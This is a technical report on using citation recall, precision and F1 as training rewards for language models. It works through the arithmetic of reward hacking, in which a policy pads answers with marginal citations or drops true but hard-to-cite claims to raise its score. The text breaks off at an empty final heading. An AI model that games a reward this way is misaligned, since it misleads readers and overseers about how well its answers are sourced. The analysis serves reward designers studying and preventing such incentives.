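# Citation recall and citation precision as training rewards, and the incentive to over-cite

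## How citations are scored and how the score becomes a reward

Many language models now answer questions by searching for documents and citing them for each statement. The citations let readers check the answer, which matters because language models also produce fluent statements that are false. Researchers have had automatic scores for citation quality since 2023, and two have become standard. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that their cited sources, taken together, support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their claim. Both scores were first used to compare finished systems. Developers now also use them as training rewards, so models shift towards citing in whatever way raises the score. Working out whether this produces well-sourced answers, or answers with too many citations and too few difficult claims, takes both arithmetic and experiments.

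### Writing and checking a cited answer

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic task with ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers. In the simplest setup, a search program finds 100-word passages, and the five best go into the model's prompt, each with a number. The prompt instructs the model to answer from these passages and to cite its sources by number in each sentence, using at most three. The model generates these numbers as ordinary text, and nothing ensures that the cited passage supports the sentence, so the model can cite passage 3 for a sentence that passage 3 contradicts.

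A *deep research agent* does the same over many steps. In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the model alternates between reasoning and calling search tools. Each result becomes part of the text the model works from, and the loop ends when the model starts its final answer.

A second model, the *verifier*, usually checks the citations because human checking is slow and expensive. It decides whether a source supports a claim, which can be a sentence (as in ALCE) or a smaller statement extracted from the answer. Some verifiers are entailment classifiers, which take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and output 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 if it does not. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter classifier named TRUE, with the cited passages as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. Other verifiers, known as language-model judges, are general-purpose language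 models with a grading instruction, and these can give intermediate grades.

It is unclear how far such a judge can be trusted. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) had both people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade cited sentences from 45 systems as fully, partly or not supported. GPT-4o's grade matched the human one in 56% of cases when the person judged from scratch, and in 72% when the person saw GPT-4o's grade first. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy because people tend to leave a suggested grade alone. The human grades aren't fully reliable either. When another judge re-assessed 537 sampled pairs, agreement was low with both GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) and the original human judge (0.07), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether a passage supports a sentence is partly a matter of opinion,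 so any reward based on a verifier's grades will be noisy.

### The ALCE definitions

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. One of them is ALCE. Several training rewards are derived from it, so its exact definitions matter.

The verifier's output is φ(premise, hypothesis), and *C* is the set of sources that a sentence *s* cites. ALCE joins all the sources in *C* into one text, the *pooled evidence*.

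- **Recall.** The sentence has recall 1 if *C* contains at least one source and φ(pooled *C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it has recall 0. The answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Precision.** A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(pooled *C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, that is, if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations suffice without it. A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has precision 0. The answer's citation precision is the average over its citations.

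If the pooled evidence does not support a sentence, every citation on that sentence scores 0, even one that supports most of it.

Take an answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | What it cites | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | source A, which supports it | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2 | source B, which supports it alone, and source C, which does not | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
| 3 | nothing | 0 | none to score |

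Two of the three sentences are supported by their citations, so citation recall is 2/3. Two of the three citations contribute support, so citation precision is also 2/3. The missing citation in sentence 3 lowers only recall, and the unneeded citation in sentence 2 lowers only precision.

ALCE reports the two numbers separately. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, are among those who merge them into *citation F1*, the harmonic mean:

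F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of recall and precision is again 2/3 here. When the two scores differ, the harmonic mean is closer to the lower one. For example, recall of 1 and precision of 0.5 give a harmonic mean of 0.67, while a plain average would be 0.75.

ALCE's version of precision penalises only some overcitation, although Thakur and colleagues describe precision as the score that penalises overcitation and recall as the one that penalises undercitation. If sentence 2 cited two sources that each supported it alone, both would score 1, and so would a third of the same kind. Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately, because human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility and readers may welcome several citations for a critical claim such as medical advice. The score therefore does not require a minimal set, although they prompted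 their models to cite a "minimum sufficient subset" of the documents. They also put recall ahead of precision, because high recall means a well-supported and truthful answer, while precision matters for the reader's convenience by reducing the number of extraneous passages to read.

The definition handles partial support badly. Suppose one source supports the first half of a sentence and another supports the second half. Neither supports the whole sentence alone, but removing either would leave part of it unsupported, so both citations score 1. If a third source repeats what the first says, either of those two can be removed without losing support, so both count as irrelevant. Precision then drops from 1 to 1/3, although only one citation is redundant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision score wrongly penalises citations with partial support. Fixing this would require a verifier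 that recognises partial support, and they found none good enough in 2023.

They compared the automatic scores with the judgments of paid annotators on a sample of answers from three systems. The two agreed on 85.1% of recall decisions (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% of precision decisions (kappa 0.525). The precision errors lean toward rejecting acceptable citations. Annotators agreed with only 66.1% of the automatic score's decisions to flag a citation as irrelevant, so they would have kept roughly one in three of the flagged citations. A policy trained on this score would sometimes be penalized for citing a useful source.

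### Recall of what?

Citation recall differs from recall in search, which is the share of the relevant documents that a system finds and which falls when the system leaves some out. Citation recall is a share of what the answer says, so it does not penalize omissions. In the example above, deleting sentence 3 raises citation recall from 2/3 to 1 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.8, whether sentence 3 was an error or the most useful thing in the answer.

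Gao and colleagues tested the extreme case by submitting the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with a citation to that result. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this scored 98.7 out of 100 on both citation recall and citation precision. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 73.6 and 63.0 in the same comparison. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the short answers that a good response needed, while ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%. Copying the whole passage raised this to 35.1% and scored 99.4 on both citation measures, though the text no longer read like a human answer. Gao and colleagues present this as evidence that their benchmark is robust, and it is, because it reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores. A training reward has that protection only if its designer adds it, usually through a *correctness reward*, a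 separate reward for containing the information that a good answer needs. Schreieder and colleagues likewise recommend that every evaluation of cited text include correctness.

### From score to reward

A language model generates text by drawing each next piece from a set of probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward to shift those probabilities. The model, called the *policy* in this setting, generates several answers to each question, including their citations, and a scoring program gives each answer a number. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new questions.

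In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that many deep research agents use, "higher-scoring" means better than the other answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, explains that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the signals are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because only differences within the group matter, a citation habit that all the answers share to the same degree is neither reinforced nor discouraged. The signal also applies to the whole answer, so if one well-chosen source raises an answer above the average, three unnecessary citations in the same answer also become more likely, at least until other comparisons correct this.

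Rejection sampling is a simpler alternative, in which the model writes several answers, the score ranks them, and the model is then fine-tuned on the best one. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, with rewards taken directly from ALCE. The model received +0.2 for each supported sentence, relevant citation and key fact included, and −0.2 for each unsupported sentence, irrelevant citation and key fact missed. In reinforcement learning, they applied each reward at the end of the sentence or citation it was for, which reduces the problem of citations that add nothing being rewarded along with good ones.

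In current agents, the citation score is usually only one part of the reward. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these agents, lists citation quality, accuracy, completeness and clarity among the criteria a language-model judge can use to set a reward. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sampled eight reports per question and trained with GRPO on a total reward that gave citations a weight of 0.2 and the report's content a weight of 0.5.

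In *reward hacking*, a model learns to earn a high score while its answers get worse by the standard that the score was meant to measure. The risk arises wherever the two can diverge, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the measured score.

Shao and colleagues note that a policy can maximise citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. To counter this, they let the grading criteria change during training, so that a new criterion could penalise the copying once it appeared.

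Even mild selection on a citation score raises the score more than the citation quality it is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues had one of their systems generate four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while recall judged by human annotators rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. On ELI5, a set of how and why questions, the automatic gain was 10.2 points and the human gain 8.9. The automatic score therefore overstated a real improvement, by a lot on ASQA and by a little on ELI5. Choosing among four answers also applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps.

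A scorer that never checks the sources does worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model only on surface features of citations. It preferred the output of models with post-training (the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant) 86% of the time, and an analysis that held the number of citations fixed showed that quantity drove the preference. The post-trained models also fabricated more references. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not vary the reward during training. A verifier prevents invented sources from earning reward, because they can't support a claim, but this doesn't settle what happens with real sources that are barely relevant.

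### Two hypotheses

The first concern is *citation padding*, the hypothesis that a policy learns to attach marginal citations because they raise its reward. A *marginal citation* adds little or no support to what the claim already has, or is unlikely to support it at all. A recall reward encourages padding because, under pooled evidence, another source may turn an unsupported sentence into a supported one and should rarely do the opposite, unless the longer text confuses the verifier. A precision reward discourages only some kinds of surplus citations. The *break-even probability* is how likely a source must be to support the claim before attaching it raises the expected reward, and it depends on the reward formula. If padding occurs, citations per claim should rise during training while the share of them that contribute falls, and a recall reward should produce more padding than a precision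 reward.

The other is *claim dropping*: leaving out a true and useful claim because it is hard to support with a citation. The deleted sentence in the worked example shows why a policy might learn this. Claim dropping should raise citation scores while lowering an independent measure of correctness or completeness, and a correctness reward with enough weight should prevent it.

A simple count of citations or claims can't confirm either hypothesis. Training is meant to make a policy cite more if it cites almost nothing at first, and an answer that loses its false sentences becomes shorter and better. To tell padding from diligence, or claim dropping from caution, researchers have to judge the added citations and the missing claims by some standard other than the training reward.

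## What a recall or precision reward pays for one more citation

A policy that has just written a sentence can cite a source for it, leave it uncited, or delete it. The reward for each choice depends on the reward formula and on the probability that the source supports the sentence. The calculations in this section are original to this report and use published formulas. They show the direction in which a reward pushes the policy, but training may stop well before the policy has moved all the way in that direction.

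### Recall alone

Suppose the reward is citation recall alone. An uncited sentence scores 0. If a source supports the sentence with probability *p*, citing it raises the expected score to *p*. A failed citation leaves the score at 0, so the break-even probability is 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same incentive in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". When a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, guessing is always at least as good as leaving the question blank.

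Each additional source raises expected recall, as long as the extra text never makes the verifier reverse a "supported" verdict. If each source independently has a 20% chance of supporting the sentence, expected recall is 0.20 with one source, 0.49 with three and 0.67 with five. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the policy that maximizes expected recall cites as many sources as it is allowed to, which is three per sentence under ALCE's limit and every page it has retrieved if there is no limit.

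Real verifiers do sometimes change their verdict when sources are added. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) paired claims from a fact-checking dataset with sentences from the wrong Wikipedia pages, which should rarely support or contradict the claims. The entailment model predicted far more contradictions there than on the correct pages. An unrelated source in the pooled evidence might cause a verifier to make the same error, although the experiment did not pool texts. Extra sources can also make the evidence too long. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) used an entailment model that reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer premises often exceeded this limit, which risked cutting off relevant text. Five 100-word passages come to roughly 650 tokens. Surplus sources can therefore lower a recall reward,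 but only through the verifier's faults, so padding is safer when the verifier is more accurate and accepts longer input.

### Recall and precision together

A precision reward puts a price on failed citations. The simplest case to calculate is the signed reward of Huang and colleagues, where each sentence gains or loses *w*₂, each citation gains or loses *w*₃, and the total is a sum. For one sentence and one candidate source, the possible totals are:

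- no citation: −*w*₂
- a citation that supports the sentence: +*w*₂ + *w*₃
- a citation that does not: −*w*₂ − *w*₃

Citing is therefore worth (*w*₂ + *w*₃)(2*p* − 1) on average. Compared with leaving the sentence uncited, the change is

2*p*·*w*₂ + *w*₃(2*p* − 1).

The first term comes from recall and is never negative. The second comes from precision and is negative when the source is more likely to fail than to succeed. The two cancel at the break-even probability, *w*₃ / (2(*w*₂ + *w*₃)).

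| Reward | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Recall only (*w*₃ = 0) | 0 |
| Recall weighted three times as much as precision | 1/8 |
| Equal weights | 1/4 |
| Precision weighted three times as much as recall | 3/8 |
| Precision only (*w*₂ = 0) | 1/2 |

Huang and colleagues set both weights to 0.2. Compared with leaving the sentence uncited, a citation that succeeds then adds 0.6 to the reward, while one that fails subtracts only 0.2, because the uncited sentence already incurs the recall penalty. The break-even probability is therefore 1/4. A source with a 30% chance of supporting the sentence adds 0.04 to the expected reward, so the policy gains by attaching citations that fail 70% of the time.

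No choice of weights moves the break-even probability above 1/2, so a designer who wants a stricter policy has to penalize a failed citation more than they reward a good one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the rule for single answers. If a correct answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above confidence *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for a threshold of 0.9. The same rule holds for citations under a precision reward alone. Adding an equally weighted recall reward triples the penalty needed, to 3*w*₃ and 27*w*₃, because the penalty must also outweigh the possible reward for turning an unsupported sentence into a supported one.

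### A second source for the same sentence

Once a sentence has a source that supports it, another source changes only the precision reward, by +*w*₃ if it supports the sentence on its own and −*w*₃ if it doesn't. The break-even probability is therefore 1/2 whatever the weights. A redundant source that clearly supports the sentence still adds the full *w*₃, because ALCE's definition counts it as relevant and the reward is summed over citations. With weights of 0.2, a sentence with one supporting source gets 0.4, with two 0.6 and with five 1.2. Huang and colleagues gave their model five passages per question, so where all five support a sentence, citing all of them triples the reward for citing one, though few readers would get three times the value.

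Often the policy isn't sure of its first source. If the first supports the sentence with probability *p* and the second, independently, with probability *q*, adding the second changes the expected reward by

*w*₃(2*q* − 1) + 2(1 − *p*)*q*·*w*₂.

The last term is the value of having a second source in case the first one doesn't support the sentence. With equal weights, the break-even value of *q* is 0.45 when the first source has a 90% chance of supporting the sentence, and 0.33 when it has a 50% chance. The incentive to add doubtful citations is therefore strongest for the sentences the policy is least sure about. Some of these extra citations are useful, since two sources with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one supports the sentence, but the reader still has to find out which.

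A KL penalty limits these effects in the reinforcement learning stage. Huang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward with a coefficient of 0.3, and it grows as the model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. If training reached the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of any single choice would grow by a factor of exp(gain / 0.3), other things equal. For a redundant supporting source, the gain is 0.2 and the factor is about 1.9, so a policy that started out adding such a source 10% of the time would end up adding it 18% of the time. For a first source that is certain to support its sentence, the gain is 0.6 and the factor is 7.4, which would raise a 50% rate to 88%. At least with these settings, the training favours needed citations much more than redundant ones.

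Their rejection sampling has no such penalty. It builds answers one sentence at a time and at each step keeps the eight partial answers with the highest summed reward. If two continuations are otherwise equal, the one with an extra supporting citation ranks higher.

### Sums and averages

The payment for redundant sources comes from adding rewards up. ALCE's own precision score is an average over citations, and this changes the calculation. If *k* of an answer's *n* citations are relevant, one more citation that is relevant with probability *q*, attached to a sentence that already has support, changes the expected precision by

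(*q* − *k*/*n*) / (*n* + 1).

Adding a citation raises the expected precision score only if its chance of being relevant exceeds the answer's current precision. At a precision of 1, a redundant source leaves the score unchanged and a doubtful one lowers the expected score. At a precision of 0.6, any source with more than a 60% chance of being relevant raises the expected score, so a policy can dilute its bad citations with easy good ones.

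*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example of easy citations. When asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, a system cited three documents for the title, which was already in the question. Such citations are accurate but useless, and according to the paper, a large number of them can heavily skew an average.

Summing and averaging also differ in how they reward extra sentences. If the reward is a sum with weights of 0.2 for recall and 0.2 for precision, every extra sentence with one supporting source adds 0.4, whether or not it helps to answer the question, so the sum favours long answers full of easily supported sentences. If the reward uses average recall, an extra sentence raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is above the current average, which favours short answers.

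### Leaving the claim out

Deleting a sentence removes both its penalties and its rewards. Under the signed sum, an omitted sentence is worth 0 and a cited one is worth (*w*₂ + *w*₃)(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 1/2. The policy then gains by omitting the sentence, and the weights change the size of that gain but not the threshold. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to decline questions, derives the same threshold for a reward that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

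With both weights at 0.2, the three choices compare as follows:

| Chance of support | Leave uncited | Cite | Omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | −0.20 | +0.24 | 0 |

When a sentence has between a 1/4 and 1/2 chance of being supported, the policy adds a doubtful citation if it has to keep the sentence, and drops the sentence if it is allowed to. Padding and claim dropping are two responses to the same difficulty, and which one a policy learns depends partly on how free it is to omit claims.

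Padding a sentence with a second citation can make its claim worth including. Suppose two sources each have a 45% chance of supporting a sentence. The sentence is worth −0.04 with one of them cited and +0.04 with both, so the policy does better to include it only if it can cite both. A limit of one citation per sentence, meant to stop padding, would lead the policy to omit this claim.

The incentive to drop claims comes from the recall reward. A precision reward alone does not penalize an uncited sentence, so the policy can keep the sentence without citing a source. A signed recall reward subtracts *w*₂ for every uncited sentence, including ones that need no source, such as "I'm happy to help". Shao and colleagues reduce this problem in their citation reward by asking a judge whether an uncited claim needs a citation and giving it full recall if it does not, but a factual claim that is hard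 to support still lowers the reward.

Averaging strengthens the incentive to drop claims. If eight of an answer's ten sentences have support, its citation recall is 0.8, and deleting the other two raises it to 1. Citation precision also rises from 0.8 to 1 if each sentence carries one citation. Averaging can also discourage claims that are likely to be supported. In an answer with recall of 0.9, adding a sentence with an 80% chance of support lowers the expected average, although it would add 0.24 to the expected signed sum. In the extreme case, the best answer under an average is a single safe sentence.

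Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect with a related reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they trained models to write long factual answers without citations. The natural reward for this task is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a web search confirms, which has the same form as average citation recall. When they optimised for factuality alone, their model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers, since one correct fact scores as well as fifty and is far easier to produce. The parallel isn't exact, because a citation reward depends on the sources the policy attaches, but under both rewards a policy can raise its score by leaving out claims that are likely to fail.

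Their remedy combines precision, a bonus that grows with the logarithm of the number of supported facts, and a bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. They added the last bonus because a model could easily add detail that didn't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

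A small change in a formula can bring this problem back. To avoid dividing by zero, Chen and colleagues calculate precision as *S*/(1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this score rises with the number of claims even when the share supported stays the same. With 80% of claims supported, four claims score 0.64 and forty score 0.78. When they retrained a model with this reward, biographies with more true but irrelevant claims scored higher, and 36% of the model's biographies contained some. Other methods that wrote long answers produced such claims about as often, so the experiment shows that the reward favors filler, but not that it causes models to write it. The retraining also used only a tenth of the original number of steps.

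### What a correctness reward changes

In Huang and colleagues' reward, each key fact on a question's list also gains or loses the answer *w*₁. Deleting the only sentence that contains a key fact therefore costs 2*w*₁. Keeping and citing the sentence now beats omitting it when

*p* > 1/2 − *w*₁ / (*w*₂ + *w*₃).

If *w*₁ is larger than half of *w*₂, keeping the sentence uncited also gives a higher reward than omitting it. With all three weights at 0.2, as in their experiments, a key fact is worth keeping however poor its sources are, because an uncited sentence loses 0.2 for recall and gains 0.4 for correctness. If *w*₁ were only 0.05, the policy would still drop a key fact with less than a 3/8 chance of support. In their ablation, removing the correctness reward slightly raised citation scores on the two long-form datasets and lowered correctness, which fits this account.

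The correctness reward protects only the facts on its list. If a sentence has probability *k* of containing a listed fact that appears nowhere else in the answer, then with equal weights the policy should keep and cite it when *p* exceeds (1 − *k*)/2. At *k* = 0.1 that threshold is 0.45, only slightly below the 0.5 that applies without a correctness reward.

Low values of *k* are probably common in open-ended answers. For ELI5, the set of how and why questions, a language model extracted the three listed statements from one reference answer, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these can be incomplete. ChatGPT's answers contained 13.5% of the listed statements, or about 0.4 per answer, so most of its sentences would have earned no correctness reward, though some of them were surely true and useful.

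QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists, has a weaker version of the reward. Once an answer has five correct items, there is no penalty for missing another, though including it still adds *w*₁. Omitting it therefore leaves the reward 0.2 lower than including it, instead of 0.4 lower, and an item is worth citing only if its chance of support is above 1/4. Below that, listing it without a citation and leaving it out give the same reward.

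A correctness reward has no effect on padding. If the sentence stays in the answer, its correctness reward is the same with or without another citation, so *w*₁ cancels out and the break-even probability remains 1/4.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that sources support a sentence individually, not in combination, and that the verifier is accurate. They also assume that the policy can accurately estimate how likely a source is to support a claim and learns to make the choice with the highest expected reward.

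If two sources each support half of a sentence and the weights are 0.2, the reward is −0.2 for citing neither, −0.4 for citing one and +0.6 for citing both. A policy that assessed each source separately would cite neither. Also citing a third source that supports the whole sentence alone lowers the reward from 0.6 to 0, because ALCE's definition then classes the first two as irrelevant.

**Verifier errors.** The reward depends on whether the verifier accepts a citation, and the verifier can be wrong. The human checks by Gao and colleagues imply that their verifier accepted about 18% of sentences with insufficient citations and rejected about 13% of those with sufficient ones. If those rates held for every source, a source with a 10% chance of truly supporting a sentence would pass 25% of the time. The break-even probability of real support under equal weights would then drop from 25% to about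 10%, and the omission threshold from 50% to about 46%. These error rates are averages over answers from a few systems, and a verifier probably makes fewer mistakes on sources that are plainly off the subject. Huang and colleagues switched to a smaller verifier for reinforcement learning to save computing time, so its error rates may have been different.

A policy is calibrated if, for example, sources it gives a 30% chance of supporting a claim do so 30% of the time. Language models are often poorly calibrated. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews evidence that their stated confidence is too high and that the rate at which they decline questions hardly changes with the penalty stated in the prompt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on right-or-wrong rewards often makes calibration worse.

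This matters less for a citation reward than it may seem. The policy doesn't need to output a probability or be given the penalty, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward on average. But it must be able to tell good sources from bad ones. If it can't distinguish sources with a 60% chance of support from sources with none, and the two kinds are equally common, the average chance of support is 30% and the policy should cite them all.

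Training may not find the best policy, even when that policy is easy to calculate. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under these rewards, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They proved for a simplified class of policies that training can instead drift towards abstaining on everything, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model stopped answering questions it could still solve. The drift occurs only if answering everything gives a negative average reward. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse early in training with a +1/0/−1 reward, when most groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions.

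If most of a policy's early citations failed, it could learn in the same way to drop claims, including ones that sources could support. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by first training their model to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers.

GRPO can also change the break-even probability. Che and colleagues show that when only one answer in a group differs from the rest, dividing by the group's standard deviation erases the size of the difference and leaves only its sign. Consider eight sampled answers that are identical except that one cites a source for a sentence the others leave uncited. Its signal is +2.6 if the citation succeeds and −2.6 if it fails, although success raises the reward by 0.6 and failure lowers it by only 0.2. The break-even probability is then 1/2 instead of 1/4, so GRPO would discourage a rare extra citation whose chance of success is between 1/4 and 1/2, even though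 the reward formula favours it. Real answers to the same question differ in many other ways, which weakens this effect.

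## Rewards that combine recall and precision, and the extra citations they still pay for

Under the signed reward, the designer's weights set how good the first source for a sentence must be, and this threshold is the same in every answer. F1 has no fixed threshold because it is a ratio, so the value of one more citation depends on what else the answer contains. Researchers also use the name F1 for several scores. One compares an answer's citations with a fixed list of correct ones, another takes the harmonic mean of ALCE's recall and precision, and a third computes an F1 for each claim and averages over claims. These three scores reward extra citations very differently. The worked examples below are new calculations from the published formulas, except where the text credits a result to a source.

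### F1 against a fixed list of correct citations

Suppose each question comes with a list of *A* correct citations, drawn up before the policy answers. Recall then has the meaning it has in search, the share of the list that the answer cites. If the answer has *n* citations and *k* of them are on the list, precision is *k*/*n*, recall is *k*/*A*, and

F1 = 2*k* / (*n* + *A*).

One more citation always adds 1 to the denominator. If it is correct, which happens with probability *q*, it also adds 2 to the numerator. Expected F1 becomes 2(*k* + *q*) / (*n* + *A* + 1), which is higher than before whenever

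*q* > *k* / (*n* + *A*) = F1 / 2.

A citation raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general version for programs that sort items into two classes: if the program's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can achieve. The two results agree because a policy that adds sources in order, from most to least likely to be correct, reaches the maximum F1 if it stops when the next source's chance is no longer more than half the current F1.

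The policy doesn't need accurate probabilities to maximize F1, because any score that ranks the items correctly is enough, given a suitable cut-off (*Optimizing F-measure*, 2012). *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) rederives the half-of-F1 rule and applies the same method to a measure that replaces the harmonic mean with a quantity proportional to precision times recall. The threshold for that measure is half the precision, so it can't exceed 1/2 either.

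A designer can shift the balance with F-beta, a weighted version of F1 in which β above 1 favours recall and β below 1 favours precision. Lipton and colleagues note that their results extend to F-beta, though they give them only for F1. The same algebra as above puts the threshold at F/(1 + β²), where F is the current F-beta score:

| Current score | β = 0.5 | β = 1 (F1) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
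| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

With β = 0.5 the threshold can rise as high as 0.8, so a precision-weighted F-beta can require better than even odds, which no choice of weights in the signed reward could do. With β = 2 the threshold never exceeds 0.2, so a good agent still gains by citing sources that fail four times in five.

The threshold rises with the score in every column, so this reward gives weaker agents more incentive to cite speculatively. Suppose there are ten correct sources and two agents each cite ten sources. The weak agent gets three right, for an F1 of 0.30, and the strong agent gets nine right, for an F1 of 0.90. If each adds a source with a 20% chance of being correct, the weak agent's expected F1 rises to 0.305 and the strong agent's falls to 0.876. A policy that starts training with poor citations would therefore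 have an incentive to guess early on, which should fade as it improves.

The incentive to over-cite would fade unevenly because a training reward scores each answer separately. Lipton and colleagues point out that whether an item clears the threshold depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% probability belongs in the positive class if it is the best one available, but not if many others are at 50%, because the best F1 is then about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3. A capable agent therefore still gains from guessing at citations when its searches found little.

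The extreme case is a policy that can't tell good sources from bad ones at all. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier with no information maximizes expected F1 by marking everything positive, however rare the positives are. Suppose a policy has retrieved 20 pages, of which 4 are on the list. Citing one page at random gives an expected F1 of 0.08, citing four gives 0.20, and citing all 20 gives 0.33. Lipton and colleagues consider this behaviour undesirable in practice. In their case study, which assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, the best strategy for F1 was to predict rare labels frequently whenever the program had lost the features that identify them.

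One advantage of a fixed list is that it doesn't shrink when the answer does. Deleting a sentence and its citation loses a possible match and leaves *A* unchanged, so a policy gains little by dropping claims. But someone has to write the list, which is difficult for open-ended questions, where the policy chooses its own claims and many different pages could support each one.

### F1 from ALCE's recall and precision

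ALCE needs no list because its recall is the share of the answer's sentences that their citations support. Suppose an answer has *N* sentences and *n* citations, and each of its *k* supported sentences has exactly one citation. Precision is then *k*/*n*, recall is *k*/*N*, and F1 is 2*k*/(*n* + *N*), which is the earlier formula with the number of sentences in place of the list's length. Adding a first source to an uncited sentence again raises expected F1 if the source's chance of supporting the sentence is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.5, this threshold is 1/4, the same as under the signed reward with equal weights.

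The difference lies in *N*, which the policy controls. Adding a new sentence with one citation adds 2 to the denominator rather than 1, so it raises the expected reward only if its chance of support exceeds F1. At an F1 of 0.6, the policy should cite a source with a 40% chance of support if it has to keep the sentence, but should omit the sentence if it can. The signed reward created the same conflict for chances of support between 1/4 and 1/2, but here the range moves as the policy improves. As with average recall, adding a sentence that is likely to be supported can still lower the expected reward of a high-scoring answer. Weaker agents can therefore gain by padding with worse sources than stronger agents can, while stronger agents have more reason to leave out claims that are probably supported.

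Redundant sources are a separate matter. They can dilute bad citations in ALCE's average precision, and F1 then rises with it. Take an answer with two sentences. The first cites a source that supports it and the second cites a source that doesn't. These are the policy's options:

| Change to the answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add two redundant supporting sources to sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
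| Remove the wrong citation from sentence 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Add a supporting source to sentence 2 and keep the wrong one | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Replace the wrong source with a supporting one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete sentence 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The redundant sources raise F1 from 0.50 to 0.60, although the reader learns nothing new and the wrong citation is still there. Every other change in the table raises F1 more. Padding can't even match removing the wrong citation, since more good citations bring precision closer to 1 without reaching it. But the other changes require the policy to detect that sentence 2 has a problem, and usually to identify which source is at fault, whereas padding only requires it to find a sentence that is easy to support.

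In a longer answer, the gain from padding looks small. If six of ten sentences have support and each sentence carries one citation, F1 is 0.60. Adding one redundant source to each of the six supported sentences raises it to 0.67, and adding a second to each raises it to 0.69. Replacing the wrong source on one unsupported sentence with a right one raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.70, slightly more than all twelve redundant citations do. The limit of three citations per sentence that Gao and colleagues applied would stop the policy from adding more. They set the limit because further citations usually did not help, but it also prevents further padding.

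### When two sources carry the same partial evidence

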